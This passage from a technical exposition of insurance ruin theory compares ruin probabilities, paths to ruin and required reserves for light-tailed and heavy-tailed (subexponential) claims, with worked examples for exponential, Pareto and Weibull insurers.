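An exponential claim that has passed 100 exceeds it by 1 on average, while a Pareto claim exceeds it by 51.

Whether a distribution is subexponential depends only on its far tail. If the ratio of two distributions' tails converges to a positive constant, either both distributions are subexponential or neither is. Suppose that 99% of an insurer's claims are exponential and 1% are Pareto. For large x, almost all claims above x are Pareto, so the tail of the mixture is about 1% of the Pareto tail and the mixture is subexponential. An actuary looking at a few hundred of these claims might see very little sign that their distribution is subexponential.

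### Record lows of the surplus

The ruin formula comes from splitting the surplus path at its record lows, with the initial reserve u counted as the first low. Each time a claim takes the surplus below its previous minimum, L denotes the distance between the old minimum and the new one. Ruin occurs when these distances add up to more than u.

In the renewal equation behind Cramér's formula, the size of the first fall below the starting level had density (λ/c)P(X > y). This integrates to 1/(1+θ), the probability that the surplus ever reaches a new low. Given that it does,

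P(L > y) = (1/m) ∫ᵧ^∞ P(X > z) dz.

This is the integrated tail distribution F_I, whose density at x is P(X > x)/m.

L, the part of a claim that lies below the old minimum, can be larger on average than a whole claim. *On multivariate modifications of Cramer Lundberg risk model with constant intensities* (Jordanova and Stehlík, 2018) gives formulas that explain this. A claim's chance of producing a new low is proportional to its size, and the old minimum divides such a claim at a uniformly random point. When the insurer in the running example has Pareto claims, the average claim is 1 but the average claim that produces a record low is 4, so L averages 2. With exponential claims, the three averages are 1, 2 and 1, and L has the same distribution as a claim.

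### The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula

Poisson arrivals have no memory, so after each record low the surplus behaves as if it were starting again from there. It reaches another low with probability 1/(1+θ), and otherwise never falls below its current minimum. The number N of record lows is therefore geometric:

P(N = n) = (θ/(1+θ)) · (1+θ)^(−n), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

Its mean is 1/θ, which is 5 for the running insurer. The distances L₁, L₂, … are independent and all have distribution F_I, so

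ψ(u) = P(L₁ + … + L_N > u) = (θ/(1+θ)) Σₙ₌₁^∞ (1+θ)^(−n) P(L₁ + … + Lₙ > u).

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchine worked on the corresponding problem for queues in the early 1930s, and actuaries also know the series as Beekman's. It is exact for every reserve and applies to both light-tailed and heavy-tailed claims, provided the net profit condition holds.

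With exponential claims, if there is at least one record low, the sum of the distances is also exponential, with mean (1+θ)/θ. This agrees with the earlier result ψ(u) = (1/1.2) exp(−u/6).

For most other distributions the sum has no closed form. Taylor notes in *A heuristic review of some ruin theory results* that the sum has the same form as the distribution of an insurer's total claims when the number of claims is geometric. Any algorithm that computes that distribution can therefore compute ruin probabilities.

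### From the exact sum to the asymptotic formula

Geiss and Geiss derive the asymptotic formula by dividing the Pollaczek–Khinchine series by P(L > u):

ψ(u)/P(L > u) = (θ/(1+θ)) Σₙ₌₁^∞ (1+θ)^(−n) · P(L₁ + … + Lₙ > u)/P(L > u).

The proof uses the assumption that F_I is subexponential in two places. By definition, it makes the ratio in the nth term tend to n. If the limit can go inside the infinite sum, the right-hand side therefore tends to

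(θ/(1+θ)) Σₙ₌₁^∞ n(1+θ)^(−n) = E[N] = 1/θ.

Moving the limit inside the sum needs its own justification, since the terms with large n might converge more and more slowly. Here subexponentiality enters again, through a bound due to Kesten. For every ε > 0 there is a constant K such that

P(L₁ + … + Lₙ > u) ≤ K(1+ε)ⁿ P(L > u) for all n and u.

Choose ε smaller than θ. The terms of the series are then at most a constant times ((1+ε)/(1+θ))ⁿ, which has a finite sum, and the dominated convergence theorem allows the exchange. The result is

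ψ(u) ~ (1/θ) P(L > u) = (λ/(c − λm)) ∫ᵤ^∞ P(X > y) dy.

The surplus reaches 1/θ record lows on average, and the drop to each one has probability P(L > u) of exhausting the reserve by itself. Combinations of smaller drops become negligible as u grows.

The argument fails for exponential claims because the terms for two or more falls have no finite limit. The ratio is 1 + u for two falls, 1 + u + u²/2 for three, and so on. Most of the ruin probability then comes from long series of moderate falls, which is why it decays at rate 1/6 although the tail of a single claim decays at rate 1.

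Foss (2010), in *Reinsurance and ruin problem*, gives a shorter heuristic that explains the integral. Between one claim and the next, the insurer gains a = c/λ − m on average, which equals θm. After n claims the surplus is typically near u + na, so a single claim that causes ruin at that point must exceed roughly this amount. Adding up the probabilities gives

Σₙ P(X > u + na) ≈ (1/a) ∫ᵤ^∞ P(X > y) dy,

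which is the same formula. Foss calls this the principle of a single big jump. Every future claim is a chance of ruin, but the size it needs keeps increasing. With a thin margin the required size increases slowly, leaving more claims that could do the damage, which is where the factor 1/θ comes from.

The integral in the ruin formula depends on the surplus growing linearly on average. If the reserve earns interest, the claim size needed to cause ruin grows exponentially over time, so claims far in the future have little effect on the ruin probability. Goldie and Klüppelberg report that for regularly varying claims the ruin probability is then proportional to P(X > u) rather than to its integral.

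With a fixed number of claims, the probability of ruin also falls as a power of capital. Zapata (2026), in *Sharp Large Deviation Estimates for Heavy-Tailed Extrema*, considers n policies and defines ruin as a single claim larger than the whole premium income. If capital exceeds the usual size of the largest claim by a factor of n^β, the probability of ruin falls roughly like n^(−αβ). Multiplying capital by c therefore divides the probability by about c^α. In the classical model the power is only α − 1, because integrating x^(−α) raises its exponent by one.

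### Why the condition is on F_I

The proof requires F_I, rather than the claim distribution itself, to be subexponential, because the terms in the Pollaczek–Khinchine sum are the distances between record lows, which have distribution F_I. The two conditions are not equivalent, but the difference has no practical effect for the usual distributions.

The ruin formula can hold even when claims are not subexponential, as a finite-mean relative of the Peter-and-Paul distribution shows. Let claims take the value 2ᵏ with probability 3/4ᵏ for k = 1, 2, …, which gives a mean of 3. The tail drops to a quarter of its value at every power of two, so the claims are not long-tailed and cannot be subexponential. Integration smooths out these drops. Between x and x + y, the tail of the integrated tail distribution F_I falls by at most a fraction 2y/x, which goes to zero as x grows with y fixed, so F_I is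 long-tailed. The tail of F_I at x/2 is also at most a fixed multiple of its value at x. Beck and colleagues list these two properties together as sufficient for subexponentiality. F_I is therefore subexponential, and the ruin formula holds for this insurer.

In the other direction, subexponential claims with a finite mean do not automatically have a subexponential F_I. Klüppelberg dealt with this gap in *Subexponential distributions and integrated tails* (1988), which gives conditions that ensure both properties at once. The survey by Goldie and Klüppelberg uses a class called S*, which consists of the distributions with finite mean m for which

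∫₀ˣ P(X > x − y) P(X > y) dy / P(X > x) → 2m as x → ∞.

Dividing by m turns the left side into the density of L₁ + L₂ at x divided by the density of L at x. Under the condition, this ratio therefore tends to 2. Integrating from x upwards gives the same limit for the tails, which is the definition of a subexponential F_I. A claim distribution in S* is also subexponential itself. The Pareto distribution with α > 1, the lognormal and the Weibull with shape below 1 all belong to S*, so an actuary who uses one of them can apply the ruin formula without further checks.

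The condition on F_I is also necessary. Goldie and Klüppelberg state the theorem as an equivalence of three conditions: F_I is subexponential, ψ(u)/P(L > u) tends to 1/θ, and the survival probability 1 − ψ(u), regarded as a distribution function, is subexponential. Korshunov (2016), in *On subexponential tails for the maxima of negatively driven compound renewal and Lévy processes*, describes the matching result for random walks with negative drift. This result covers insurers whose claims do not arrive as a Poisson process, with the average net gain per claim in place of θm.

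A weaker result holds when F_I is not subexponential but its tail stays within constant factors of a subexponential tail. Beck and colleagues prove that ψ(u) then stays within constant factors of P(L > u), although the ratio ψ(u)/P(L > u) need not converge as u grows.

### Who proved the formula

Goldie and Klüppelberg attribute the theorem for the classical model to Embrechts and Veraverbeke's *Estimates for the probability of ruin with special emphasis on the possibility of large claims* (1982), which built on a 1979 paper by Embrechts, Goldie and Veraverbeke. They credit Teugels (1975) with recognising that subexponential distributions matter for insurance. Pakes (1975) and Veraverbeke (1977) had obtained early versions of the theorem for waiting times in queues. Klüppelberg, Kyprianou and Maller likewise credit Veraverbeke and the papers of 1979 and 1982 with the ruin estimates for insurers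 that have no Lundberg exponent.

Beck and colleagues call the result the Pakes–Veraverbeke–Embrechts theorem. Foss also lists Borovkov and Cohen as sources for it. Jordanova and Stehlík attribute it to Goldie and Klüppelberg, whose survey credits the earlier authors. "Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula" is a reasonable short name for the version used here.

### The running insurer with Pareto claims

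With P(X > x) = (1 + x/2)^(−3) and m = 1, integration gives P(L > x) = (1 + x/2)^(−2). The loading is 0.2, so 1/θ = 5 and

ψ(u) ≈ 5(1 + u/2)^(−2)

for large u. Solving for the reserve that gives a target ruin probability ε,

u ≈ 2(√(5/ε) − 1).

| Target ruin probability | Reserve by the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 139 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 445 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,412 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4,470 |

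Each tenfold reduction in the ruin probability requires multiplying the reserve by about √10, or 3.2, whereas with exponential claims it requires adding only 13.8. In general, for regularly varying claims with tail index α, the factor is about 10^(1/(α−1)), which is 2.2 for α = 4, 10 for α = 2 and 100 for α = 1.5. As α approaches 1, the mean claim becomes infinite and no premium is large enough.

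A reserve of 139 would cover 139 average claims, and only about one claim in 350,000 exceeds it. The ruin probability is about 350 times the probability that a given claim exceeds the reserve, because the insurer keeps receiving claims indefinitely while its surplus grows by only 0.2 per claim on average.

Raising the premium helps less than it does with light-tailed claims. The loading affects only the constant 1/θ, so halving the loading to 0.1 doubles the ruin probability at every large reserve. For exponential claims, the same change made ruin about 100 times as likely at a reserve of 60, because the loading also affects the exponent R. Even with a loading of 100%, the Pareto insurer would need a reserve of about 61 for a ruin probability of 1 in 1,000, and each further tenfold reduction in that probability would multiply the required reserve by about 3.2.

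Reserves do not grow by a constant factor for every subexponential distribution. With the Weibull claims above, whose tail is exp(−√(2x)), the formula becomes

ψ(u) ≈ 5(1 + √(2u)) exp(−√(2u)).

At a reserve of 5,000, the Weibull insurer needs about 235 more, an increase of less than 5%, to reduce its ruin probability by a further factor of ten. The Pareto insurer would have to more than triple its reserve. Yet the Weibull claims have the larger variance, 5 against 3, so ranking the two insurers by claim variance would put their ruin probabilities at large reserves in the wrong order.

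Like Cramér's formula, this one is only asymptotic, and it is useless for small reserves. At u = 0 it gives 5, while the true ruin probability is 0.83, and it stays above 1 until the reserve reaches about 2.5.

There is a simple lower bound that holds at every reserve. The sum of the distances between record lows is at least as large as the largest of them, so ψ(u) is at least the probability that one of the N distances exceeds u. Since N is geometric, this probability is

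P(L > u) / (θ + P(L > u)).

The bound is exact at u = 0 and approaches the asymptotic formula for large u. For a ruin probability of 1 in 1,000, it implies a reserve of at least 139, which matches the formula to the nearest unit. The bound leaves out cases where several smaller falls together exhaust the reserve, so the true ruin probability at 139 is above 1 in 1,000 and the insurer needs to hold more than the table shows.

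Actuaries have other methods for reserves at which the asymptotic formula is unreliable. *Comparison of Ruin Probability Estimates in the Presence of Heavy Tails* (Konstantinidis, 1999) compares four estimates for Pareto claims, including the Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula. Another of the four, by Goovaerts and De Vylder, solves the renewal equation on a grid and gives upper and lower bounds on ψ(u).

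## What the path to ruin looks like in each case

The formulas for ψ(u) give the probability of ruin but don't describe how it happens. If an insurer with a large reserve and light-tailed claims fails, its surplus probably fell steadily over a long period in which claims came slightly too often and were slightly too large. If its claims were subexponential, business was probably normal until one claim exceeded its entire surplus.

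### What eventual ruin implies about the first claim

Most of the difference already shows in the first claim. Suppose it arrives after a time w and has size x. The surplus is then u + cw − x, so the probability of eventual ruin changes from ψ(u) to ψ(u + cw − x). By Bayes' rule, such a first claim is more common among insurers that eventually fail than among insurers in general, by the factor

ψ(u + cw − x) / ψ(u).

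With light-tailed claims, Cramér's formula makes this factor tend to exp(Rx) · exp(−cRw) as u grows. Conditioning on eventual ruin therefore multiplies the claim size density by exp(Rx) and the waiting time density by exp(−cRw), up to constants, so large claims and short waits become more likely. An exponential waiting time with rate λ becomes one with rate λ + cR, which equals λE[exp(RX)] by the definition of R.

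For the insurer in the running example, with exponential claims, R is 1/6 and the new claim rate is 1.2. The claim density exp(−x) becomes proportional to exp(−5x/6), so claims are still exponential but have mean 1.2. The share of claims above 5 is 2.3 times what it was before, but still only 1.6%.

With subexponential claims, the factor tends to 1 because ψ(u) itself is long-tailed. For the Pareto insurer with a reserve of 1,000, a first claim of 10 multiplies the probability of ruin by about 1.02, compared with 5.3 for the exponential insurer. Knowing that the Pareto insurer will eventually fail therefore gives almost no information about its first claim or any fixed number of early claims.

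### A long run of slightly bad claims

The light-tailed result holds for the whole path, not only its beginning. Asmussen showed in *Conditioned Limit Theorems Relating a Random Walk to its Associate* (1982) that if ruin occurs from a large reserve, the claims and waiting times up to ruin behave as if they came from the reweighted law. For example, the fraction of claims below any given size converges to its value under the reweighted law.

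The proof compares the probability of each path under the two laws. Under the reweighted law the insurer loses money on average, so ruin is certain. A path that ends in ruin with a deficit D has a total net loss of u + D, and its original probability is its reweighted probability times exp(−R(u + D)). For any event A that depends only on the path up to ruin,

P(A and ruin) = exp(−Ru) · E\*[exp(−RD); A],

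where E\* is the average under the reweighted law, taken here over the paths on which A happens. If A covers every path, the left side is ψ(u). Dividing one formula by the other gives

P(A | ruin) = E\*[exp(−RD); A] / E\*[exp(−RD)].

The numerator is at most P\*(A), the reweighted probability of A, and the denominator tends to Cramér's constant C. So for large u, conditioning on ruin makes an event at most about 1/C times as likely as it is under the reweighted law. For the running insurer, 1/C is 1.2. Any event whose reweighted probability goes to zero must therefore also become negligible among actual ruins. This lets Asmussen carry over the law of large numbers, which makes the surplus fall at a constant average rate under the reweighted law. (Actuaries use the same change of law to simulate ruin efficiently.)

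On the path to ruin, the surplus falls at a rate of λE[X exp(RX)] − c. For the insurer in the running example, 1.2 claims arrive per unit of time at an average cost of 1.2, for a total of 1.44. Premiums bring in 1.2, so the surplus falls by 0.24 per unit of time, and a reserve of 60 runs out after about 250 units. In a normal period of that length, the insurer would pay about 250 claims costing 250 in total. On the path to ruin, it pays about 300 claims costing 360, which uses up the 300 it receives in premiums and the reserve of 60.

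None of these claims needs to be unusually large. The largest of 300 exponential claims with mean 1.2 averages about 7.5, compared with about 6 for the largest of 250 ordinary claims. If the reserve were larger, the bad period would have to last longer to cause ruin, but it would be no worse per unit of time.

### How long the decline takes

Asmussen also found that the time to ruin is approximately normal, with a mean proportional to u and a standard deviation proportional to √u. For the insurer in the running example, the mean is 4.17u and the standard deviation is 15.8√u. At u = 60, the standard deviation is 122, nearly half the mean, and the distribution is still visibly skewed. At u = 6,000, the standard deviation is 1,225 and the mean is 25,000.

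The surplus stays close to a straight line from u to zero, with deviations that grow like √u. Halfway to ruin from a reserve of 60, the surplus has a mean of about 30 and a standard deviation of about 15. From a reserve of 6,000, the mean is 3,000 and the standard deviation is 147. The decline therefore looks steady only when the reserve is large compared with the usual variation in claims.

The normal distribution also leads to an approximation for the probability of ruin by time t. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the running insurer with exponential claims has

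ψ(u) · Φ((t − 4.17u) / (15.8√u)).

For a reserve of 10, this approximation gives a 13.8% probability of ruin within 100 units of time, compared with an exact value of 14.0%. Within 10 units, it gives 4.1%, compared with an exact 2.4%. Asmussen thought insurance practitioners would regard most of the paper's results as curiosities, but not some of these approximations. Von Bahr had already proved this one in the same generality in 1974.

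The last few claims before ruin do not follow the reweighted law, because the final claim has to take the surplus below zero and large claims are more likely to do this. For the insurer in the running example, with a large reserve, the surplus just before ruin averages 2.2 and the deficit averages 1, so the final claim averages 3.2. About one ordinary claim in 25 is at least that large. Asmussen proved that the last few claims have a limiting distribution as u grows, so the final claim, although larger on average than those before it, does not keep growing with the reserve.

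### Normal business until one claim

In *Large deviations results for subexponential tails, with applications to insurance risk*, Asmussen and Klüppelberg (1996) essentially confirmed what they called the folklore that, in the subexponential case, one big jump causes ruin. The surplus grows at its usual average rate c − λm until a single claim exceeds the entire surplus.

Foss's heuristic for the ruin formula therefore also gives the time of ruin. In continuous time, the probability that ruin occurs in a short interval dt is about

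λ P(X > u + (c − λm)t) dt.

Dividing by the total over all t, which is the ruin formula, gives the density of the ruin time among insurers that fail, in the form in which Glynn (2010), in *Recent Results in Heavy-tailed and Dependent Risk Theory*, states it. In terms of the integrated tail, where L has distribution F_I,

P(ruin after time t | ruin) ≈ P(L > u + (c − λm)t) / P(L > u).

For the Pareto insurer, P(L > x) is (1 + x/2)^(−2) and the surplus grows by 0.2 per unit of time. With a reserve of 60, the right-hand side is (1 + t/310)^(−2). Setting this equal to 1/2 gives a median of 310(√2 − 1), or about 128 units of time.

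The times vary a lot around this median. One ruin in ten occurs within 17 units and one in ten after more than 670. The mean is 310 and the variance is infinite. A larger reserve lengthens all these times by roughly the same factor, so the relative spread does not shrink as it does with light-tailed claims.

Goldie and Klüppelberg give a limit for ruin within a time proportional to the reserve u. For the Pareto insurer, the fraction of eventual ruins that happen by time uT tends to 1 − (1 + 0.2T)^(−2) as u grows, which is 31% for T = 1 and 70% for T = 4.17. For the exponential insurer, by contrast, the fraction tends to 0 if T is below 4.17 and to 1 if T is above it.

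### Pareto and exponential ruin times

How fast the ruin time grows with u depends on the claim distribution through a(u), the average excess of a claim above u, which the previous section compared across distributions. The surplus takes a time of order a(u)/(c − λm) to grow by a few multiples of a(u), and by then a claim large enough to cause ruin is much less likely. Asmussen and Klüppelberg showed that the ruin time divided by a(u) has one of two limiting distributions, provided the claim distribution satisfies a regularity condition from extreme value theory.

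If claims are regularly varying with tail index α > 1, then a(u) is close to u/(α − 1). Multiplying u by a constant divides the tail of L by a fixed power of that constant, so the limiting distribution of the rescaled ruin time is Pareto with tail index α − 1. For lognormal claims, and for Weibull claims with shape below 1, a(u) grows more slowly than u. The tail of L is then approximately exponential over a few multiples of a(u), and so is the distribution of the rescaled ruin time. According to the extreme value theory that Goldie and Klüppelberg use, these are the only possible limits.

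In the Weibull example of the previous section, with tail exp(−√(2x)), a(u) is 1 + √(2u). At a reserve of 5,000 this is 101, so with the same loading of 20% the ruin time is roughly exponential with a mean of about 500. By then the surplus has grown by only about 2%. At the same reserve, the Pareto insurer's median ruin time is over 10,000, by which time its surplus has grown by about 40%. The Pareto insurer therefore remains at risk long after most of the Weibull insurer's risk has passed.

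### The surplus before ruin and the deficit after it

With subexponential claims, both the surplus just before ruin and the deficit just after it are large. To leave a deficit above y at time t, a claim must exceed u + (c − λm)t + y. Adding up over t as before gives

P(deficit > y | ruin) ≈ P(L > u + y) / P(L > u).

In *Ruin Probabilities and Overshoots for General Lévy Insurance Risk Processes*, Klüppelberg, Kyprianou and Maller (2004) proved that the difference between the two sides goes to zero whenever F_I is subexponential, without the extra regularity condition that the limiting ruin times require. Because F_I is long-tailed, the right-hand side tends to 1 for every fixed y, so the probability that the deficit exceeds any fixed amount tends to 1 as u grows. With light-tailed claims, the distribution of the deficit converges instead.

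For regularly varying claims, the deficit is roughly proportional to the reserve. The Pareto insurer with a reserve of 60 has a median deficit of about 26 and a mean of 62. If the tail index α is 2 or less, the mean deficit is infinite. For lognormal and Weibull claims, the deficit is of order a(u), so it grows more slowly than the reserve.

The table gives averages for the running insurer at u = 60. The Pareto column uses the limiting formulas.

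| | Exponential claims | Pareto claims |
|---|---|---|
| Change in surplus per unit of time before ruin | −0.24 | +0.2 |
| Time to ruin | about 250 | 310 |
| Surplus just before ruin | 2.2 | 122 |
| Claim that causes ruin | 3.2 | 184 |
| Deficit | 1 | 62 |

The growth in the surplus before ruin has the same distribution as the deficit, which is why both average 62 in the Pareto column. With regularly varying claims, a later ruin tends to leave a larger deficit, because a claim that exceeds a larger surplus exceeds it by more on average. When the limit is exponential, the growth and the deficit are asymptotically independent, so knowing the time of ruin doesn't help predict the deficit.

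### Conspiracies and catastrophes

In the light-tailed pattern, a rare event happens because the whole system behaves slightly differently from normal, as if its parts had conspired. Wang and Rhee (2024) call this the conspiracy principle in *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*. In the heavy-tailed pattern, which they call the catastrophe principle, a few components deviate enormously and the rest of the system is indistinguishable from normal. The single big jump principle is the special case in which one deviation is enough, as for an insurer with no cap on its claims. Wierman uses the same names in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*.

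The word "conspiracy" is slightly misleading, because the claims in the model are independent and their distribution never changes. The reweighted law appears only when we look back at the insurers that failed. An insurer halfway along such a path still faces claims from the original distribution and will probably recover.

Both principles describe typical paths in the limit of large reserves, and neither excludes the other kind of ruin. The exponential insurer with a reserve of 60 could fail because of a single claim above 60, but only about one in 10²¹ of its ruins would happen this way. Glynn points out that with light-tailed claims, other kinds of path are exponentially less likely than the typical one. With power-law tails, they are less likely only by a factor of order 1/u, so the heavy-tailed description becomes accurate much more slowly as u grows.

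The Pareto figures at u = 60 are rough because they are based on the surplus growing in a straight line. Over 310 units of time, the standard deviation of total claims is about 35, more than half the reserve, so some ruins will come from a large claim that hits after ordinary losses have reduced the surplus.

### Warning signs in the surplus

The exponential insurer usually has warning before ruin. Suppose it starts with 60 and sets an alarm for when the surplus falls below 30. Its claims are so small that a single claim will almost never take the surplus from above 30 to ruin. When ruin follows the alarm, it comes about 125 units of time later on average, which leaves time to raise premiums or find more capital.

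Most alarms would still be false. The probability that the surplus ever falls below 30 is 0.56%, and if it does, the probability of ruin is only 0.67%, or about 1 in 150. Ruin becomes more likely than not only when the surplus is down to about 3. But false alarms are tolerable if they are this rare and the response is affordable. Das and Kratz design such systems in *On Devising Various Alarm Systems for Insurance Companies*, using the history of the insurer's risk process to decide when to raise an alarm and how much capital to add.

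The same alarm would be of little use to the Pareto insurer in a typical ruin. At the median ruin time its surplus is about 86, and a single claim takes it past 30 to below zero. Because the surplus has grown, the probability of ruin under the asymptotic formula has halved since the start. An observer who kept recalculating ψ at the current surplus would therefore get the lowest value just before the claim that ruins the insurer.

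Earlier dips in the surplus give no better warning. Klüppelberg and colleagues' results give the limiting distribution of the surplus's lowest point before the fatal claim. For the classical model, the probability that this point is more than y below the initial reserve tends to ψ(y), which is also the probability that an insurer with the same claims and premiums ever falls that far below its starting level. In the running example, the worst dip averages 10 under this limiting distribution, whether or not the insurer is about to fail.

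Past claims would not help much in predicting ruin either. In 128 units of time, the Pareto insurer receives about 128 ordinary claims, and the largest is typically between 9 and 10. The claim that ruins it has a median size of about 122.

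## Thin margins, finite reserves and capped claims

The single big jump principle describes a limit in which the reserve grows while the premium margin stays fixed and claims have no upper bound. Real insurers have finite reserves and often thin margins, and many pass their largest claims on to a reinsurer. Under those conditions, heavy-tailed claims can also cause ruin through many moderate losses, or through two or three large claims together.

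### Why a thin margin favours accumulation

In the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, ruin occurs when N falls to new record lows add up to more than the reserve u. The average fall is μ = E[X²]/(2m), and the average of N is 1/θ, which is 5 with a loading of 20% and 100 with a loading of 1%. When N is large, the total is usually close to Nμ, so ruin occurs if N is greater than about u/μ. Write ρ = 1/(1+θ) for the share of premiums that goes on expected claims. Since N is geometric, the probability of this is about

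ρ^(u/μ).

When the margin is thin, the probability of ruin is close to exp(−(1−ρ)u/μ), so it falls exponentially with the reserve u even if claims are heavy-tailed. Queueing theorists call this the heavy-traffic approximation.

The Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula, (1/θ)P(L > u), falls only as a power of u when claims are regularly varying. The two approximations don't contradict each other, because one is a limit for vanishing margins and the other a limit for growing reserves. Olvera-Cravioto, Blanchet and Glynn (2011), in *On the Transition from Heavy Traffic to Heavy Tails*, let both happen at once and found where the first gives way to the second. For regularly varying claims with tail index α > 2, the threshold is

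u\* = (1/(1−ρ)) · log(1/(1−ρ)) · (α−2)E[X²]/(2m).

As the margin shrinks to zero, the exponential approximation becomes accurate at every reserve up to (1 − ε)u\*, and the Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula at every reserve above (1 + ε)u\*, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1.

The threshold comes from setting the two approximations equal and taking logarithms. Leaving out constants, this gives

(1−ρ)u/μ ≈ (α−1) log u − log(1/(1−ρ)).

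The solution u is 1/(1−ρ) times a factor that grows much more slowly, so log u is roughly log(1/(1−ρ)). The right-hand side is then about (α−2) log(1/(1−ρ)), and multiplying by μ/(1−ρ) gives u\*. Because α > 2, E[X²] is finite, and therefore so is μ.

The exponential approximation also helps explain the spurious "adjustment coefficient" of 0.1 from the two-moment formula for the Pareto insurer. The coefficient equals θ/μ, which for a thin margin is almost the same as (1−ρ)/μ. The formula therefore describes how the ruin probability falls at first, and is wrong only at larger reserves.

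Light-tailed claims have no such transition. Olvera-Cravioto and colleagues note that for these claims exp(−Ru) becomes accurate at all reserves at once as the margin vanishes. The two-moment exponential is also accurate over a wider range, for reserves small compared with 1/(1−ρ)².

### Adding the two routes to ruin

Olvera-Cravioto and colleagues also give a single approximation that covers both sides of the threshold:

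ψ(u) ≈ (1/θ) · γ · P(L > u) + ρ^(u/μ), where γ = 1 − ρ^(u/μ) · (1 + (1−ρ)u/μ).

The first term is the Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula multiplied by a factor γ < 1, and the second is the probability of ruin by accumulation. The factor γ excludes the paths with more than u/μ record lows because the second term already includes them. As u grows with everything else fixed, γ tends to 1 and the second term becomes negligible.

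For the Pareto insurer, μ = 2 and ρ = 1/1.2. At a reserve of 30, the accumulation term is (1/1.2)^15, or 0.065. The Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula gives 0.0195, and γ reduces this to 0.015. The total is 0.080, about four fifths of it from accumulation. The exact ruin probability is 0.0765, almost four times what the Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula alone gives.

A more detailed version of the approximation replaces (1/θ) · γ · P(L > u) with a sum over the number of record lows. If there are n record lows, n − 1 ordinary falls have used up about (n−1)μ of the reserve, so the large fall only has to exceed u − (n−1)μ. Olvera-Cravioto and colleagues compared both versions with simulated values, including a case with ρ = 0.95 and α = 3.1, and found the detailed version more accurate.

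The Pareto insurer has a thicker margin than that. The exact values below come from inverting the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula numerically.

| Reserve u | Exact ψ(u) | Embrechts–Veraverbeke | Two-term | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.139 | 0.438 | 0.433 |
| 30 | 0.0765 | 0.0195 | 0.0800 | 0.108 |
| 60 | 0.0153 | 0.0052 | 0.0093 | 0.0189 |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
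| 300 | 0.00026 | 0.00022 | 0.00022 | 0.00025 |

The two-term approximation is accurate at a reserve of 30 partly by luck, since it is too high at 10 and much too low at 60. The detailed version is too high at moderate reserves but within a few per cent of the true value from 100 onwards. The Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula gives only about half the true value at 100 and is still 14% too low at 300.

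### How many ruins come from one claim

The earlier lower bound on ψ(u), P(L > u)/(θ + P(L > u)), is the probability that at least one fall to a new record low exceeds u. Dividing it by the exact ruin probability shows that such a fall accounts for at most 25% of the Pareto insurer's ruins from a reserve of 30, 34% from 60, 53% from 100 and 86% from 300.

Only a minority of this insurer's ruins from a reserve of 60 happen because the surplus grows normally until one claim exceeds all of it. Some of the others are also sudden. If ordinary losses reduce the reserve from 60 to 50 and a claim of 55 follows, most people would still blame the claim.

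The required reserves also need correcting. For a target ruin probability of 1 in 1,000, the Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula gives the Pareto insurer a reserve of 139. The exact ruin probability at that reserve is 1.5 in 1,000, and the insurer needs about 165 to reach its target.

The margin also matters more than the formula implies. At a reserve of 139, halving the loading to 10% multiplies the ruin probability by about four, from 0.15% to 0.64%, rather than by two as in the formula, because the thinner margin gives ordinary losses much more time to accumulate.

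### Why the threshold is so far off

The threshold formula puts the transition for the Pareto insurer at 6 × log 6 × 2, or about 21.5, but accumulation still dominates at a reserve of 30. Except at very small reserves, the accumulation term ρ^(u/μ) is larger than the Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula until about u = 56.

The threshold formula is a limit as the margin approaches zero, and a loading of 20% is far from it. At u = 56 the accumulation term is about exp(−5.1), but the derivation kept only log 6, or about 1.8, of the 5.1 in the exponent. The dropped parts become relatively unimportant as the margin shrinks, but extremely slowly. Even with a loading of 1%, the formula gives about 930, while the two approximations cross near 1,810.

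So an actuary shouldn't use u\* as a cut-off for choosing between the formulas, but it does show what moves the transition. A thinner margin moves it to larger reserves, a little faster than in proportion to 1/(1−ρ). A larger tail index α also moves it to larger reserves if the mean and E[X²] are fixed, because very large claims are then rarer and only become the main danger at a higher reserve.

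These results apply to regularly varying claims. For Weibull claims, Olvera-Cravioto and colleagues cite a companion paper showing that there can be an intermediate range of reserves where neither approximation holds.

### A fixed cap on claims

If a reinsurer pays the part of every claim above K, the insurer pays at most K per claim. The insurer's claims are then light-tailed, so R exists and Cramér's formula C exp(−Ru) is accurate for large enough reserves.

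The right approach is less obvious when K is large and the reserve is moderate. Actuaries often model capped claims with heavy-tailed distributions, arguing that a heavy tail fits better in the range that matters. Asmussen and Pihlsgård (2004) set out to test this argument in *Performance analysis with truncated heavy–tailed distributions*.

The study compared simulated ruin probabilities with Cramér's formula and the Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula in 12 cases, at reserves up to about ten times the cap. Claims were Pareto with tail (1+x)^(−α), and the tail index α was 3/2 or 5/2, which gives means of 2 and 2/3. Expected claims were 40% or 80% of premiums, which corresponds to loadings of 150% and 25%. The caps were 10, 100 and 1,000.

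They were surprised to conclude that it is "virtually always better" to use Cramér's exponential formula, even for small reserves and large caps. Without allowance for the cap K, the Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula was wrong by orders of magnitude at reserves above K. With the cap built in, its estimate dropped to zero near u = K, because no single fall can then exceed K. It did best with α = 5/2, a cap of 1,000 and the larger loading, but even then it was hardly more accurate than Cramér's formula for reserves below the cap.

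Accumulation explains much of this. If the Pareto insurer of the running example caps its claims at 100, R is about 0.056 and C about 0.42. At a reserve of 30, Cramér's formula gives a ruin probability of 0.080. The exact value without the cap is 0.0765, and the cap can lower it only slightly. The Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula gives 0.0195. Because the crossing is at 56, ruin at most reserves below the cap comes largely from accumulation, which an exponential describes well.

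But "virtually always" is too strong for larger caps. With a cap of 1,000, the same insurer has an R of about 0.012 and a C of about 0.11. At a reserve of 500, Cramér's formula gives 0.00025. The exact probability is at most 0.000087, its value without a cap, so Cramér's formula is nearly three times too high. The Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula gives 0.000079, which is much closer. Asmussen and Pihlsgård judged the fit largely from graphs whose vertical axes span many powers of ten, where an error of this size is hard to see.

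### What the cap does to R

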